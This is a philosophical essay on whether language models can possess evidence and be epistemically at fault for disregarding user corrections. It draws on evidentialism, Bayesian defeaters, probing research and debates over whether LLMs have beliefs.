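# Whether language models can have evidence, and be epistemically at fault for ignoring it

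## What it means to have evidence and to ignore it

Evidence is whatever bears on whether a claim is true. Philosophers developed their theories of evidence mostly with people in mind, though Gardiner (2021), in *Evidence*, allows that "perhaps" robots rely on it too. Users often correct language models, and sometimes the models repeat the old answer. Users then say that the model ignored the evidence. Taken literally, this means both that the model had evidence of its mistake and that disregarding it was the model's own failing, and neither claim is obvious.

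### One correction, five cases

Suppose a programmer asks a model about a library function that loads a table from a file. The model answers that the function drops blank rows. According to the library's documentation, it keeps them. What happens next can go several ways:

- Case A: The programmer pastes the documentation into the prompt. The source is reliable and the correction is true. The model repeats that the function drops blank rows.
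- Case B: The programmer pastes in the same sentence from an equally credible source, but this time the documentation contains an error and the function really does drop blank rows. Nothing on the page gives the error away. The model repeats its answer, which happens to be right.
- Case C: The true correction is one sentence deep in a very long document, all of which is in the prompt. The sentence leaves no measurable trace on later processing: if researchers swap it for a neutral sentence, they find no difference in the activity that leads to the answer. The model repeats its answer.
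- Case D: The model can open web pages. The true correction is on a page one tool call away. The model never opens the page, and it repeats its answer.
- Case E: The model outputs "drops blank rows", but researchers can read "keeps blank rows" off its internal activity with a probe, a small classifier that they have trained for the purpose.

A neutral word for what the model does in Cases A to D is disregard: it fails to change its answer or its confidence after a correction, whatever the cause. (Case E fits the word only if information inside the model counts as a correction available to it, and that is part of the dispute.)

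A model's answer can draw on both its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers that training fixes. They determine how the model processes any input and contain whatever it remembers about the function. The context is the text the model is processing now, including the conversation, pasted documents and tool results. In Case A, the weights and context support different answers. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this conflict in *When LLMs Lag Behind*. They collected 270 changes to functions in popular Python libraries, all released after December 2023, and asked 11 models for example code while a note in the prompt described the change. With only the note, 74.64% of the examples adopted the change at least in part. Among the examples that did not, 16.4% used the old function. Other examples contained invented functions or wrong parameters, and applying a correction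 badly is different from ignoring it. The models were also old or small by 2026 standards (GPT-4o-mini was one). So Case A does occur, but less often than the headline failure rates suggest.

We also can't tell Case A from Case C by reading a log of what was in the context. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) evaluated agents, models that act through tools over many steps, with a long-term memory attached. In 55 episodes on the hardest tasks, the memory system retrieved the correct, latest value and showed it to the agent. The agent acted on it in 30. To find out whether the other 25 were like Case A or Case C, somebody would have to look inside the model. Sometimes the text never reaches the model. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) notes that the software around an agent may truncate or compress long tool outputs, or write them to a file that the agent has to open. A correction in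 an unopened file belongs with Case D, even if the user believes that the model "got" the whole document.

In the small literature on Case D, *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) deals with agents that search, receive a list of candidate documents, and answer without reading any of them. Its remedy is a rule in the surrounding software that can reject a final answer until the agent has opened a document. For Case B, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a failure in which a web search returned the wrong value of an identifier and the system used it to compute its result, even though the model's weights held the right value.

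### Internal activity and probes

Case E requires some background on how models process text. A model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers and revises that list through a series of layers, the last of which produces the next word. These lists are the model's internal activity. An internal representation is a pattern in them that carries information and that the model uses to produce its output.

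*LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical way to train a probe. Researchers attach a correct answer to a question and record the model's activity at the last token, then do the same with an incorrect answer, for many questions. At every layer they train a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of pair apart, and they keep the layer where it works best. Such probes can identify the right answer even when the model's output is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe trained on trials in which the model had given the wrong candidate out of roughly fifty. In one setting the probe found the right candidate 73.9% of the time, 37 times chance. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) summarizes work by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that a model can rank the right answer highest internally and still systematically fail to output it.

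But a probe is also trained, and it may have learned something other than what the model "thinks". *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) recovered correct results from the activity of models that had given wrong ones. Probes could also read the numbers in the original problem from that activity with almost perfect accuracy, so the probe might have been doing the arithmetic itself. A probe could also appear to detect what the model "thinks" when it has only picked up the length of the prompt. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicts, better than chance, whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests.

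Even a clean result shows only that the model contains the information. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) distinguishes three things: what a system contains, which an outside examiner could in principle recover; what it uses in reaching and keeping its conclusions; and what is available to its self-assessment, its own judgment about whether those conclusions are justified. These three can differ. In one test by Orgad and colleagues that Agolli cites, a probe separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. Case E, as it stands, guarantees only that the model contains the right answer.

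### Evidence, and having it

In ordinary talk, evidence means physical objects like those a detective collects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) recounts that philosophers have variously identified it with sense data, stimulations of the sense organs, the propositions a person knows, or a person's current mental states. On each account, evidence is whatever can affect which beliefs a person is justified in holding. Evidentialism holds that a person is justified in believing a claim exactly when their evidence supports it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* stresses that only the evidence a person has counts, so a fingerprint that nobody has found doesn't justify anyone's belief about the burglar.

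Perrine (2018), in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession*, reviews the standard accounts of what it takes to possess evidence. On a narrow view, which Richard Feldman has defended, people possess only the evidence they are thinking of at the moment. Combined with evidentialism, this has the absurd result that they lose most of their knowledge whenever they fall asleep. On a wide view, they possess everything stored in their minds. Kevin McCain objects with the case of Sara, who has a memory of rain on a particular day when she was three, buried so deeply that only years of therapy could bring it back. It is hard to believe that Sara is now justified in any opinion about that day's weather. McCain therefore proposes a middle view, on which people possess the evidence they are aware of or are disposed to bring to mind when they consider the question. Perrine offers a counterexample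 in Ray, a prejudiced scholar whose own sound studies support one of his beliefs. Ray surely still has this evidence, since he could summarize the studies if asked, but only the prejudice comes to mind when he considers why he holds the belief.

Case C resembles Sara's, except that the sentence about blank rows is still there, and a more specific question ("What does the section on loading files say?") might elicit it. Whether the model possesses it could then depend on whether possession requires that the original question elicit it, or only that some question would.

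Philosophers also disagree about whether a subject's evidence depends on the outside world. Internalists hold that internal states alone determine it, so internal duplicates have the same evidence. Externalists deny this. Duplicates of people appear only in thought experiments, usually ones in which a demon feeds somebody the same experiences in a radically different world. Language models can actually be duplicated, since two copies of the same weights, given the same text, go through the same computation (leaving aside the randomness in how a model picks its words). If the prompts match word for word, the models in Cases A and B are internal duplicates, and the cases differ only in the library. An internalist must then credit both models with the same evidence. If that evidence includes the claim that the function keeps blank rows, the model in Case B has false evidence. Some internalists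 accept this consequence, but *Even if it might not be true, evidence cannot be false* (2021) argues against it.

Three accounts of evidence matter most for judging the five cases. The first identifies a model's evidence with its internal representations. The second is Timothy Williamson's thesis that a subject's evidence is all and only what it knows (E=K). The third, from Simion's *Resistance to Evidence*, identifies evidence with facts that the subject is in a position to know and that raise the probability of the claim, whether or not the subject has taken them in.

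### Support, and what removes it

Having a document is useful only if it supports something. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) uses the Bayesian definition, in which evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if H is more probable given E than without it, disconfirms H if H is less probable, and is irrelevant if the probability is unchanged.

Let H be that the function keeps blank rows. Before the documentation arrives, suppose the other evidence makes H 0.3 probable. Suppose also that the source would assert H with probability 0.9 if H were true, and with probability 0.1 if H were false. Bayes' rule then gives

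P(H | E) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

The correction makes the answer that was less likely much more likely than the other. These are probabilities on the evidence, and the model's actual confidence may be quite different. The calculation is the same in Cases A and B. With these numbers, about one such correction in five is false (0.07 / 0.34), and Case B is one of them. A false correction is misleading evidence, and anyone who follows it ends up wrong without having been unreasonable. The result also depends heavily on how probable H was beforehand. If that probability had been only 0.05, the same correction would have raised it to about 0.32, and the old answer would still have been more likely.

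A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. In Case A, the correction is a defeater for the model's first answer, but corrections can be defeated too. Following John Pollock, philosophers distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite claim. If a second, independent source with the same track record denies that the function keeps blank rows, the probability of H falls from 0.79 back to 0.3. An undercutting defeater removes the evidence's support for the claim. If the pasted page turns out to describe a different library whose function has the same name, the page is equally likely to contain its sentence whether H is true or false, so the probability also returns to 0.3.

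Other information is about the reasoner. For example, a reviewer with an excellent record might warn that answers like this one usually rest on bad reasoning, without identifying a particular error. This warning is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether one's reasoning was sound. It bears on the blank rows only indirectly, through what it suggests about that reasoning.

Having justification for a belief is different from holding the belief on that basis. Ray has good studies and believes their conclusion, but out of prejudice, so on the evidentialist picture he has justification for his belief but doesn't base the belief on it. Something similar can happen with a model. Suppose that in Case A the model had switched to "keeps blank rows", but that it switches whenever a user objects, with or without documentation. Its new answer would fit the evidence without being based on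 it. A corrected answer is therefore only a weak sign that a model responded to its evidence, and the same is true of a repeated answer as a sign that it didn't, since its confidence in the correction may have risen from 0.2 to 0.45, which is too little to change the output.

### What the charge requires

"It ignored its evidence" makes five claims at once, and the charge fails if any one of them does.

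1. There is a state that evidence can bear on. The model needs something like a belief, or a degree of confidence, about blank rows. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the charge at this point, since on its account language models neither form beliefs nor adjudicate evidence.
2. The model possesses the evidence. This is easiest to defend in Case A. In Case C the correction is in the context and idle, in Case D it is outside the context altogether, and in Case E the information is inside the model but perhaps of use only to the researchers.
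3. The evidence supports the correction, strongly enough and after allowing for defeaters, that keeping the old answer with the old confidence is out of line with it.
4. The model fails to respond. Checking this requires a measure of confidence, and there are several. Kim and colleagues used the confidence that a model states, the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, and its consistency over repeated samples. When they supplied explanations that reached the right answer by luck, the last two measures rose slightly and the first showed no significant change.
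5. Some standard makes the failure a fault. A paperweight fails to respond to evidence too, and nobody holds it against the paperweight.

People who reject good evidence are not always at fault either. Simion describes a detective who finds the butler's bloodied gloves and written confession but can't bring himself to believe that the butler, who is his friend, did it. She contrasts him with a woman who doubts true expert testimony about vaccines because neighbours who have always been reliable tell her the opposite. The neighbours' testimony is a misleading defeater, so her lowered confidence in the experts is justified, while the detective has only his friendship with the butler. When a model ignores good evidence, the failure may instead be a product defect for which only the people who built or deployed the model are at fault.

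## Whether a language model has beliefs that evidence could bear on

A language model that repeats "drops blank rows" ignores the documentation only if it has a belief about blank rows, or a state enough like one, that the documentation should have changed. A scanner that copies a page of documentation doesn't ignore it, because a scanner has no beliefs for the page to contradict.

As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosopher Grace Helton argues that anyone who has a belief ought to change it when strong counter-evidence arrives, and that nobody ought to do what they can't do. So a state that a subject can't revise in light of evidence is not a belief. This seems to count against language models having beliefs, because their weights stay the same however many documents a user pastes in. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models also learn within a context.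 For instance, after a few worked examples in the prompt, they often do better on the next one. On this reply, the revisable beliefs are in the activity that a prompt sets off, while the weights hold fixed representations that guide answers but don't have to respond to evidence. The charge in Case A can then concern only the model's state while it processes the documentation, and the model is not at fault if what its weights store about the function stays the same.

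Helton's argument also has the odd consequence that only a model that can respond to evidence can be accused of ignoring it. A model that no correction could ever change would have no beliefs, and so would never count as ignoring evidence.

### Behaviour or inner states

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour and that behaviour is sufficiently complex. On this view, we attribute beliefs and desires together. A system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. Its inner workings don't directly matter.

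For an interpretationist, the repeated sentence in Case A is weak evidence of a belief, and it would help to see what else the model does with the function. Suppose the programmer asks for a script that reports how many rows a file has, including blank ones. If the model writes code that counts the blank lines separately and adds them to the length of the loaded table, the script works only if the function drops blank rows. A belief that the function drops them would then explain both the repeated sentence and the code. If the script just reports the length of the table, it works only if the function keeps blank rows, and the repeated sentence looks more like recitation.

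One objection is that language models only produce text, which hardly counts as acting. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that much human action also takes place in text, and that coding agents now write and debug programs over many steps and revise their plans when tests fail. They still have doubts, because users set the agents' goals, sessions often begin with no memory of earlier ones, and training may produce a mix of tendencies that depend on the prompt, with no clear order among the goals. The first two reasons matter little in Case A, since a model can have a goal that a user gave it and can hold a belief about blank rows for just one conversation. The third is more worrying, because the interpretationist can't work out what a model believes unless it has a fairly steady goal.

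Representationalists, including Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role in the system. To represent something, a state must carry information that the system uses, and it must also be possible for the state to be wrong, as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A state can be wrong only if it has the function of carrying that particular information, a function it might acquire in training.

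Millière and Buckner describe a way to check whether a mistake comes from a misrepresentation. Suppose a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb, and researchers find that its internal activity represents the subject as plural. They change only that information to "singular". If the model then produces a singular verb, they have good evidence that a wrong internal state caused the error. For Case A, researchers would look for a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes "drops" from "keeps", switch it, and see whether the answer and the row-counting script both change. If only the answer changes, the pattern controls wording and is a poor candidate for a belief about the function.

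Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models have internal representations, but leave open whether any of them are beliefs. They expect the representationalist's question to be easier to settle, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

A model contains a huge number of patterns, and most of them are nothing like beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four criteria for picking out the ones that are, which Millière and Buckner summarize. Take a pattern that supposedly encodes which claims the model treats as true:

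- Accuracy: the representation should track the truth. The pattern meets this criterion if it generally marks true claims as true and false ones as false. It fails if it marks them no better than a coin would. A single mistake about blank rows can't disqualify it, or there would be no false beliefs.
- Coherence: the representation should be logically and semantically consistent. A pattern that marks "drops blank rows" as true should mark "keeps blank rows" as false. It fails if it regularly marks both as true.
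- Uniformity: the same method of decoding should work across subjects. A probe trained on statements about geography should also work on statements about software. If every subject needs its own probe, the researchers have probably found several different things.
- Use: the model must employ the representation in producing its output. If researchers alter the pattern and the answers change to match, it passes. If the answers stay as they were, it fails, however well it tracks the truth.

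Levinstein and Herrmann tested some popular probes and found that they did worse than chance on negations of the statements they had been trained on, so the probes had probably learned to recognize something like a simple positive sentence from Wikipedia. This is a failure of the probes, and the models might still have beliefs that better methods would find.

None of the four criteria mentions evidence. A representation could meet them all because its training data were accurate, yet never change when a user pastes in documentation that corrects it. A model can be at fault for ignoring evidence only if it has a state that such corrections can change. Coherence may seem to guarantee this, since a model that accepts the documentation but keeps its old answer contradicts itself.

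### Which models ought to be coherent

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they violate a norm that applies to them, whereas a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it. They first ask whether a norm of coherence applies to language models, and then whether the models meet it.

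Their argument starts from the idea that beliefs are supposed to be true. Someone who believes they are head chef at a French restaurant is making a mistake if they aren't, but someone who only imagines it is not. A model fresh from pretraining has learned only to predict how text continues. Its internal states work as they should if they help with the prediction, and an inaccurate but simpler picture of the world might help more than an accurate one. So none of its states are beliefs, even if they represent the world.

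Further training can change what the states are for. When developers reward truthful answers, for example by having people rate a model's outputs, truth becomes part of the standard its states must meet, and those states can become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera feed, or training text selected for its truth, could do the same. They admit the difficulty that human raters reward what they take to be true. Raters also reward brevity and helpfulness, so truth is at most one aim among several. Still, the programmer in Case A is presumably using a chat model trained this way, and on this argument such a model can have beliefs.

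If a model's states aim at truth, they should also be coherent, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. A model that only predicts text need not avoid contradictions, since text from the internet contradicts itself.

To extend this to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues need a way to measure them. Let p be the claim that the function keeps blank rows. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to yes, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more". Call this sum as(p), for assent. The sum for the replies that amount to no is ds(p), for dissent. The model's degree of belief in p is

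cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Dividing assent by the sum of assent and dissent removes evasive replies from the calculation. Suppose that without the documentation, a model assigns probability 0.12 to assent, 0.48 to dissent and 0.40 to evasive replies. Its degree of belief in p is 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.2. If adding the documentation to the prompt changes assent to 0.27 and dissent to 0.33, its degree of belief rises to 0.27 / 0.60 = 0.45. The model can still give the same answer in both cases, so comparing only its answers can miss this change.

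Degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and Hofweber and colleagues take their argument for this from the philosopher James Joyce. It uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between degrees of belief and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so a lower score is better. Suppose a model believes to degree 0.7 that the function keeps blank rows and to degree 0.6 that it doesn't. If the function keeps them, the score is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45, and if it doesn't, the score is 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65. The pair 0.55 and 0.45 is coherent because it adds up to 1, and it scores 0.405 and 0.605 respectively, so it is closer to the truth either way. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of degrees of belief has a coherent rival that is closer to the truth in every case.

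Keeling and Street, whose criticism Millière and Buckner report, doubt that the probability of a word such as "yes" can be converted into a degree of belief in a claim about the world. They also doubt the alternatives, because randomness in text generation distorts the confidence a model states, and consistency over repeated samples depends on settings that the user controls. Hofweber and colleagues note that their own definition captures only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it would give wrong results for a model that lies.

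### From coherence to evidence

Hofweber and colleagues don't think that norms of responding to evidence apply to present models. People get evidence from perceiving the world and from what others tell them, but they find it unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. They point out that developers can change a model's beliefs by training it further or editing its weights, but these changes come from outside the model, so they are not rational responses on its part. After such a change, the model is still under pressure to be coherent.

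Coherence alone doesn't require a response to the documentation in Case A. Suppose the model accepts that the page reads "keeps blank rows", trusts the page and still believes that the function drops them. Coherence requires the model to change at least one of these attitudes but doesn't determine which, so the model could stop trusting the page.

The same gap appears with degrees of belief. In the earlier calculation, the claim that the function keeps blank rows had a probability of 0.3 before the documentation and 0.79 given the documentation. Suppose a model's degrees of belief match these figures, but it reads the documentation and stays at 0.3. If it also lowers its degree of belief given the documentation to 0.3, so that it now treats the documentation as worthless evidence, its degrees of belief are coherent both before and after the change. The mistake is in the change itself, which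 a norm about beliefs at a single time doesn't rule out.

Aiming at truth can give a model a reason to respond to evidence. If a model initially gives a claim a probability of 0.3, but estimates that the claim would be 0.79 probable given a certain page of documentation, then it can expect to be more accurate by updating when that page is pasted in. By its own initial estimate, staying at 0.3 has an expected Brier score of 0.79 × 0.7² + 0.21 × 0.3² ≈ 0.41, while moving to 0.79 has an expected score of 0.79 × 0.21² + 0.21 × 0.79² ≈ 0.17, and lower scores are better. So a model that ought to be coherent because it aims at truth has the same kind of reason to respond to evidence, provided that it has any. Hofweber and colleagues don't take this step because they doubt that models have evidence. But the changes they discuss are training and editing, whereas pasting in a page is much closer to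 telling the model something, and they count being told something as one of the ways people get evidence.

### From answering a question to having beliefs

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) begin with ordinary observations, for instance that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. Millière and Buckner reconstruct the rest of the argument as follows. Our everyday judgments about whether a person has answered a question are reliable, and they should count for language models too, so they give a strong initial justification for thinking that models answer questions. But answering makes sense as an action only if the one who answers has beliefs and intentions. The justification therefore extends to attributing beliefs and intentions to models, along with the whole network of mental states that these presuppose.

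Cappelen and Dever do not need a theory of how a language model produces its answers, and they reject two common arguments that it has no beliefs. One is to infer from "it is autocomplete" that "it is just autocomplete", which is no better than inferring that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he is a basketball player. The other is to infer from a model's bizarre mistakes that it has no mind. Children sometimes give irrelevant answers or make things up, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts.

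They also discuss things that ChatGPT supposedly lacks, including justification, without which it couldn't know anything. They reply that language models have evidence that justifies their beliefs. This fits the main argument, because if answering brings beliefs with it, it may bring grounds for them too. A sceptic can instead argue that the model has no evidence, so it has no beliefs and never really answered. The two sides disagree about whether it is more certain that the model answered or that it has no evidence.

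Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, they have shown only that a model can have evidence. Someone reading the conversation can see that the model answered but can't tell whether it ignored the documentation, because Cases A and C can look the same.

### Pattern completion as a rival explanation

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc argue that language models complete patterns and have no beliefs. They picture the vocabulary as a network of tokens, with links representing the probability that one token follows another in a given context. Generating an answer is a random walk through this network. The process selects continuations by how likely they are, not by whether they are true, and connecting the model to documents makes it more convincing but not more knowledgeable. On this account, the documentation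 in Case A changed some probabilities but the old answer was still the most likely continuation, and the model had no belief to revise.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give a test for arguments of this kind in *Deflating Deflationism*. An explanation makes talk of beliefs unnecessary only if it is incompatible with the explanation in terms of beliefs and better than it.

The random-walk explanation doesn't obviously compete with an explanation in terms of beliefs. Neuroscience could in principle explain a person's reply without mentioning beliefs, and few people conclude that the person has none. The random walk also describes only how the system draws words from a set of probabilities, not how the network computes those probabilities. A representationalist would look for beliefs in that computation.

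The explanation that the model predicts tokens is simpler but not clearly better, since it would have fitted Case A just as well if the model had accepted the correction. "The model believes that the function drops blank rows" is riskier, because it predicts how the model will write the row-counting script. Some sceptics do make risky predictions, for example that a model will fail when somebody rewords a task. As Grzankowski and colleagues point out, those predictions come from the hypothesis that models match superficial patterns. Models could predict tokens whether or not that hypothesis is true.

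Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also make more specific claims that would count against models having beliefs. They hold that models have no internal signal of uncertainty and can't track their own reliability. The probes that separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones are evidence against the strongest version of this, but not against the weaker claim that models make little use of the difference. The three authors also say that models lack things human judgment involves, such as perception, motives and a stake in the outcome. This would rule out belief only if belief requires those things, which is controversial. Hofweber and colleagues have the better argument of this type. They identify what pretraining leaves out, explain why belief needs it, and accept that later training could supply it.

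Grzankowski and colleagues defend the modest view that even if Fodor's account leaves out much of human belief, it may still describe a simpler mental state, which they call F-belief. An F-belief is an internal state that has the usual causal role of a belief and a content that can be true or false. If models have F-beliefs, the model in Case A has a state that can be mistaken and that the documentation could correct.

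### Contradictory answers

Another sceptical argument is that a model with some ability would succeed on every version of a task, and models often don't. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the text stressed that the surgeon was a man. This resembles Case A, since the models gave a familiar answer despite what the text said. But many people similarly answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that it was Noah. So overlooking what a text says is compatible with having beliefs about the matter.

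Contradictory answers are harder to explain away, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider them potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. If slightly rewording a question changes a model's answer from "drops" to "keeps", the model may have no view about blank rows.

A model with a steady degree of belief of 0.6 would still give different answers to the same question, because the software picks words partly at random. But if the model puts the probability that the function keeps blank rows at 0.9 under one wording and 0.1 under another, no single degree of belief fits, and the repeated answer in Case A may be an effect of how the programmer phrased the question. Asking in twenty different wordings before pasting in the documentation would help to check this. If the model gives the same answer to nearly all of them, the documentation has something stable to revise.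 If the answers split evenly, the documentation should still shift the split, but it would be misleading to say that the model clung to its belief.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. The charge in Case A can still hold on this view, because everything happens in one conversation. But if the programmer pasted in the documentation yesterday and the model repeats its old answer in a new conversation today, today's agent can't be charged with ignoring the correction, because it never received it.

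Their other suggestion is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. Case A fits poorly with this particular goal, since a model that wanted to please the programmer would presumably have accepted the correction. The suggestion also undermines Hofweber and colleagues' proposed measurement, which uses a model's answers as a guide to its beliefs.

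Hofweber and colleagues point out that a contradiction might show that a model is incoherent, or that it has faithfully learned from contradictory text. To tell which, researchers would have to control what the model learns from.

### Experiments with models trained from scratch

In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained small models from scratch on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which work like "is older than" and "is younger than". In its logic, if a is older than b and b is older than c, then a is older than c, and nothing is older than itself. Because the language is so small, they could measure a model's degrees of belief and check them against the rules.

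After the initial training, the models' beliefs were inconsistent even though each training text was consistent. The voting paradox may explain this. Suppose one text ranks a above b above c, another ranks b above c above a, and another ranks c above a above b. Two of the three put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a, so a model that learns the majority view on each pair ends up with a circular ranking.

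Betz and Richardson then trained the models on texts the models had generated themselves, and their degrees of belief gradually became more coherent. When the researchers introduced new evidence, the models that continued this self-training adjusted their other beliefs in response, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Self-training was crucial for keeping the beliefs coherent as they changed. Betz and Richardson conclude that suitably trained models can be epistemic agents.

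The result shows that word prediction can produce something like rational belief revision, at least in a tiny world. It is less informative about Case A, because these models revised their beliefs while their weights were changing, whereas the programmer's model has to respond to the documentation with its weights fixed.

In a follow-up, Hofweber and colleagues trained a new model on partly artificial text with a known amount of incoherence. The model's probabilities appeared to track that amount, but existing methods for updating its beliefs fell far short of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Shai and colleagues that is closer to Case A. It trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences generated by a hidden process. The arrangement of their internal activity matched what theory predicts for an ideal observer who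 infers the state of the process from its output. This is updating within a context, but the sequences were much simpler than a page of documentation.

### If there are no beliefs

If the sceptics are right that nothing in a language model is a belief, then "The model ignored its evidence" is literally false. But the documentation was still in the prompt, and the answer didn't change. Hofweber and colleagues mention a thin sense of "rational" in which a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do. A model that people use to answer questions about their documents is supposed to take those documents into account, so it has failed in this sense. This criticism, like a complaint about a faulty thermostat, doesn't require the model to have evidence. The programmer does have evidence, and would be at fault for trusting the model over the documentation without a good reason.

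A language model might also have something between full belief and no belief. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by David Chalmers to look for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that resemble beliefs and desires but lack some of the features these have in people. Suppose researchers find a state in the model that carries the information "drops blank rows", guides both its answers and its code, and usually changes when a user supplies documentation. If that state doesn't change in Case A, "ignored" is a reasonable description of what went wrong, even for somebody who reserves the word "belief" for people and animals.

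Fictionalists think that models have no beliefs but that it is useful to pretend they do. They can still say that a model ignored a correction, but the usefulness of the pretence doesn't justify blaming the model.

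## Evidence as what the model represents internally

Suppose the model in Case A has a belief about blank rows, or something close enough to one. It ignored its evidence only if the pasted documentation became part of that evidence. Internalists think this depends on the model's internal states, but they disagree about which states count, and on some of their views the model may have no evidence at all.

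### Three internalist views

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman defend mentalism, the view that two people who are exactly alike mentally are justified in believing the same things. Perrine notes that they call experiences ultimate evidence and beliefs intermediate evidence. For example, seeing a wet street supports the belief that it has rained, which in turn supports the belief that the tennis match is off.

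Mentalism leaves open which states count as mental. If guiding answers is enough to make a representation mental, the model's representation of the documentation can be evidence whether or not the model is conscious. But if beliefs can only pass on support that they got from experience, a model without experiences has no support to pass on. To credit such a model with evidence, a mentalist has to count something other than experience as ultimate evidence, and the obvious candidate is the model's representation of the text in its prompt.

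Accessibilism is stricter because it requires that the subject be able to become aware of the evidence by reflecting. The motivation is that it seems unfair to criticize people for overlooking something they had no way of noticing. In Case A, the model would have to be able to draw on the documentation when it considers whether its answer is justified. This kind of access is defined by what a system can do, so an unconscious model might have it.

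Other internalists start from how things seem. Michael Huemer holds that if a claim seems true to someone and they have no defeater, they have at least some justification for believing it. A seeming differs from a belief, since two equal lines in an optical illusion can still seem unequal to someone who has measured them. Philosophers usually take seemings to be conscious experiences. Declan Smithies ties justification to consciousness more tightly, holding that it depends entirely on people's experiences and on other states, such as stored beliefs, that are suitably connected to conscious judgment.

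On Smithies' view, if the model isn't conscious, it has no evidence in any of the five cases, however well it handles documents. Huemer's principle alone doesn't imply this, because it describes one way to get justification and leaves open whether there are others.

Blindsight is a common reason for thinking that consciousness matters for evidence. Some people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet when researchers make them guess what is there, they do much better than chance. They seem to have information about the object but no evidence, which could be because they aren't conscious of it or because they don't use the information unless somebody forces them to guess. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a patient who learns to guess without prompting, so that the right answer comes to mind and can be used in reasoning, still without any visual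 experience. If this patient has evidence about the object, then ordinary blindsight patients lack evidence because they lack access to the information, and consciousness may be unnecessary; otherwise, Smithies is right. People's intuitions about this patient differ, and nobody has an accepted test for consciousness in language models, so the functional versions of internalism are easier to test.

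### Information that a model contains

Agolli's distinction between the information a model contains, the information it uses and the information available to its self-assessment helps to separate these versions. Mentalists could require only that the model uses the information, whereas accessibilists will want it to be available to the model's self-assessment. Merely containing the information is too weak a requirement for either. Suppose a user pastes in an encrypted message together with its key. An examiner with the right program could recover the message from the model's activity, but if the model can't decrypt it, containing that information doesn't give the model evidence of what the message says.

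The scores quoted earlier, 0.85 for a probe and 0.74 for the model's own judgment, come from Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They had four small models (two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) write free-form answers to questions from ten datasets. They marked each answer right or wrong and trained a probe to predict the mark. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

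The scores depended heavily on which token the probe read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the information was strongest at "Hartford". The probe that scored 0.85 on trivia questions read the activity of one of the Mistral models at the answer itself. A probe at the last token of the reply scored only 0.71. On the same questions, Llama 3 showed a similar gap between the probe, at 0.83, and the model's own judgments, at 0.73. That gap was much wider for Mistral on mathematics, where the probe scored 0.92 and the model's own judgments 0.60. On a test of identifying whom a pronoun refers to, the probe again scored 0.92, while the model's own judgments were worse than chance.

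These comparisons favour the probe, which had learned from answers the researchers had already marked. The model had no such training in judging itself, so a lack of practice, rather than a lack of access, may explain part of the gap.

The probes also transferred poorly. When a probe trained on one dataset was tested on another, it rarely did better than a method that used only the probabilities of the model's output words. Most exceptions involved tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. This is evidence against a single internal signal for "this is true", so the signals that the probes detect do badly on the uniformity criterion.

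In another test, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once.

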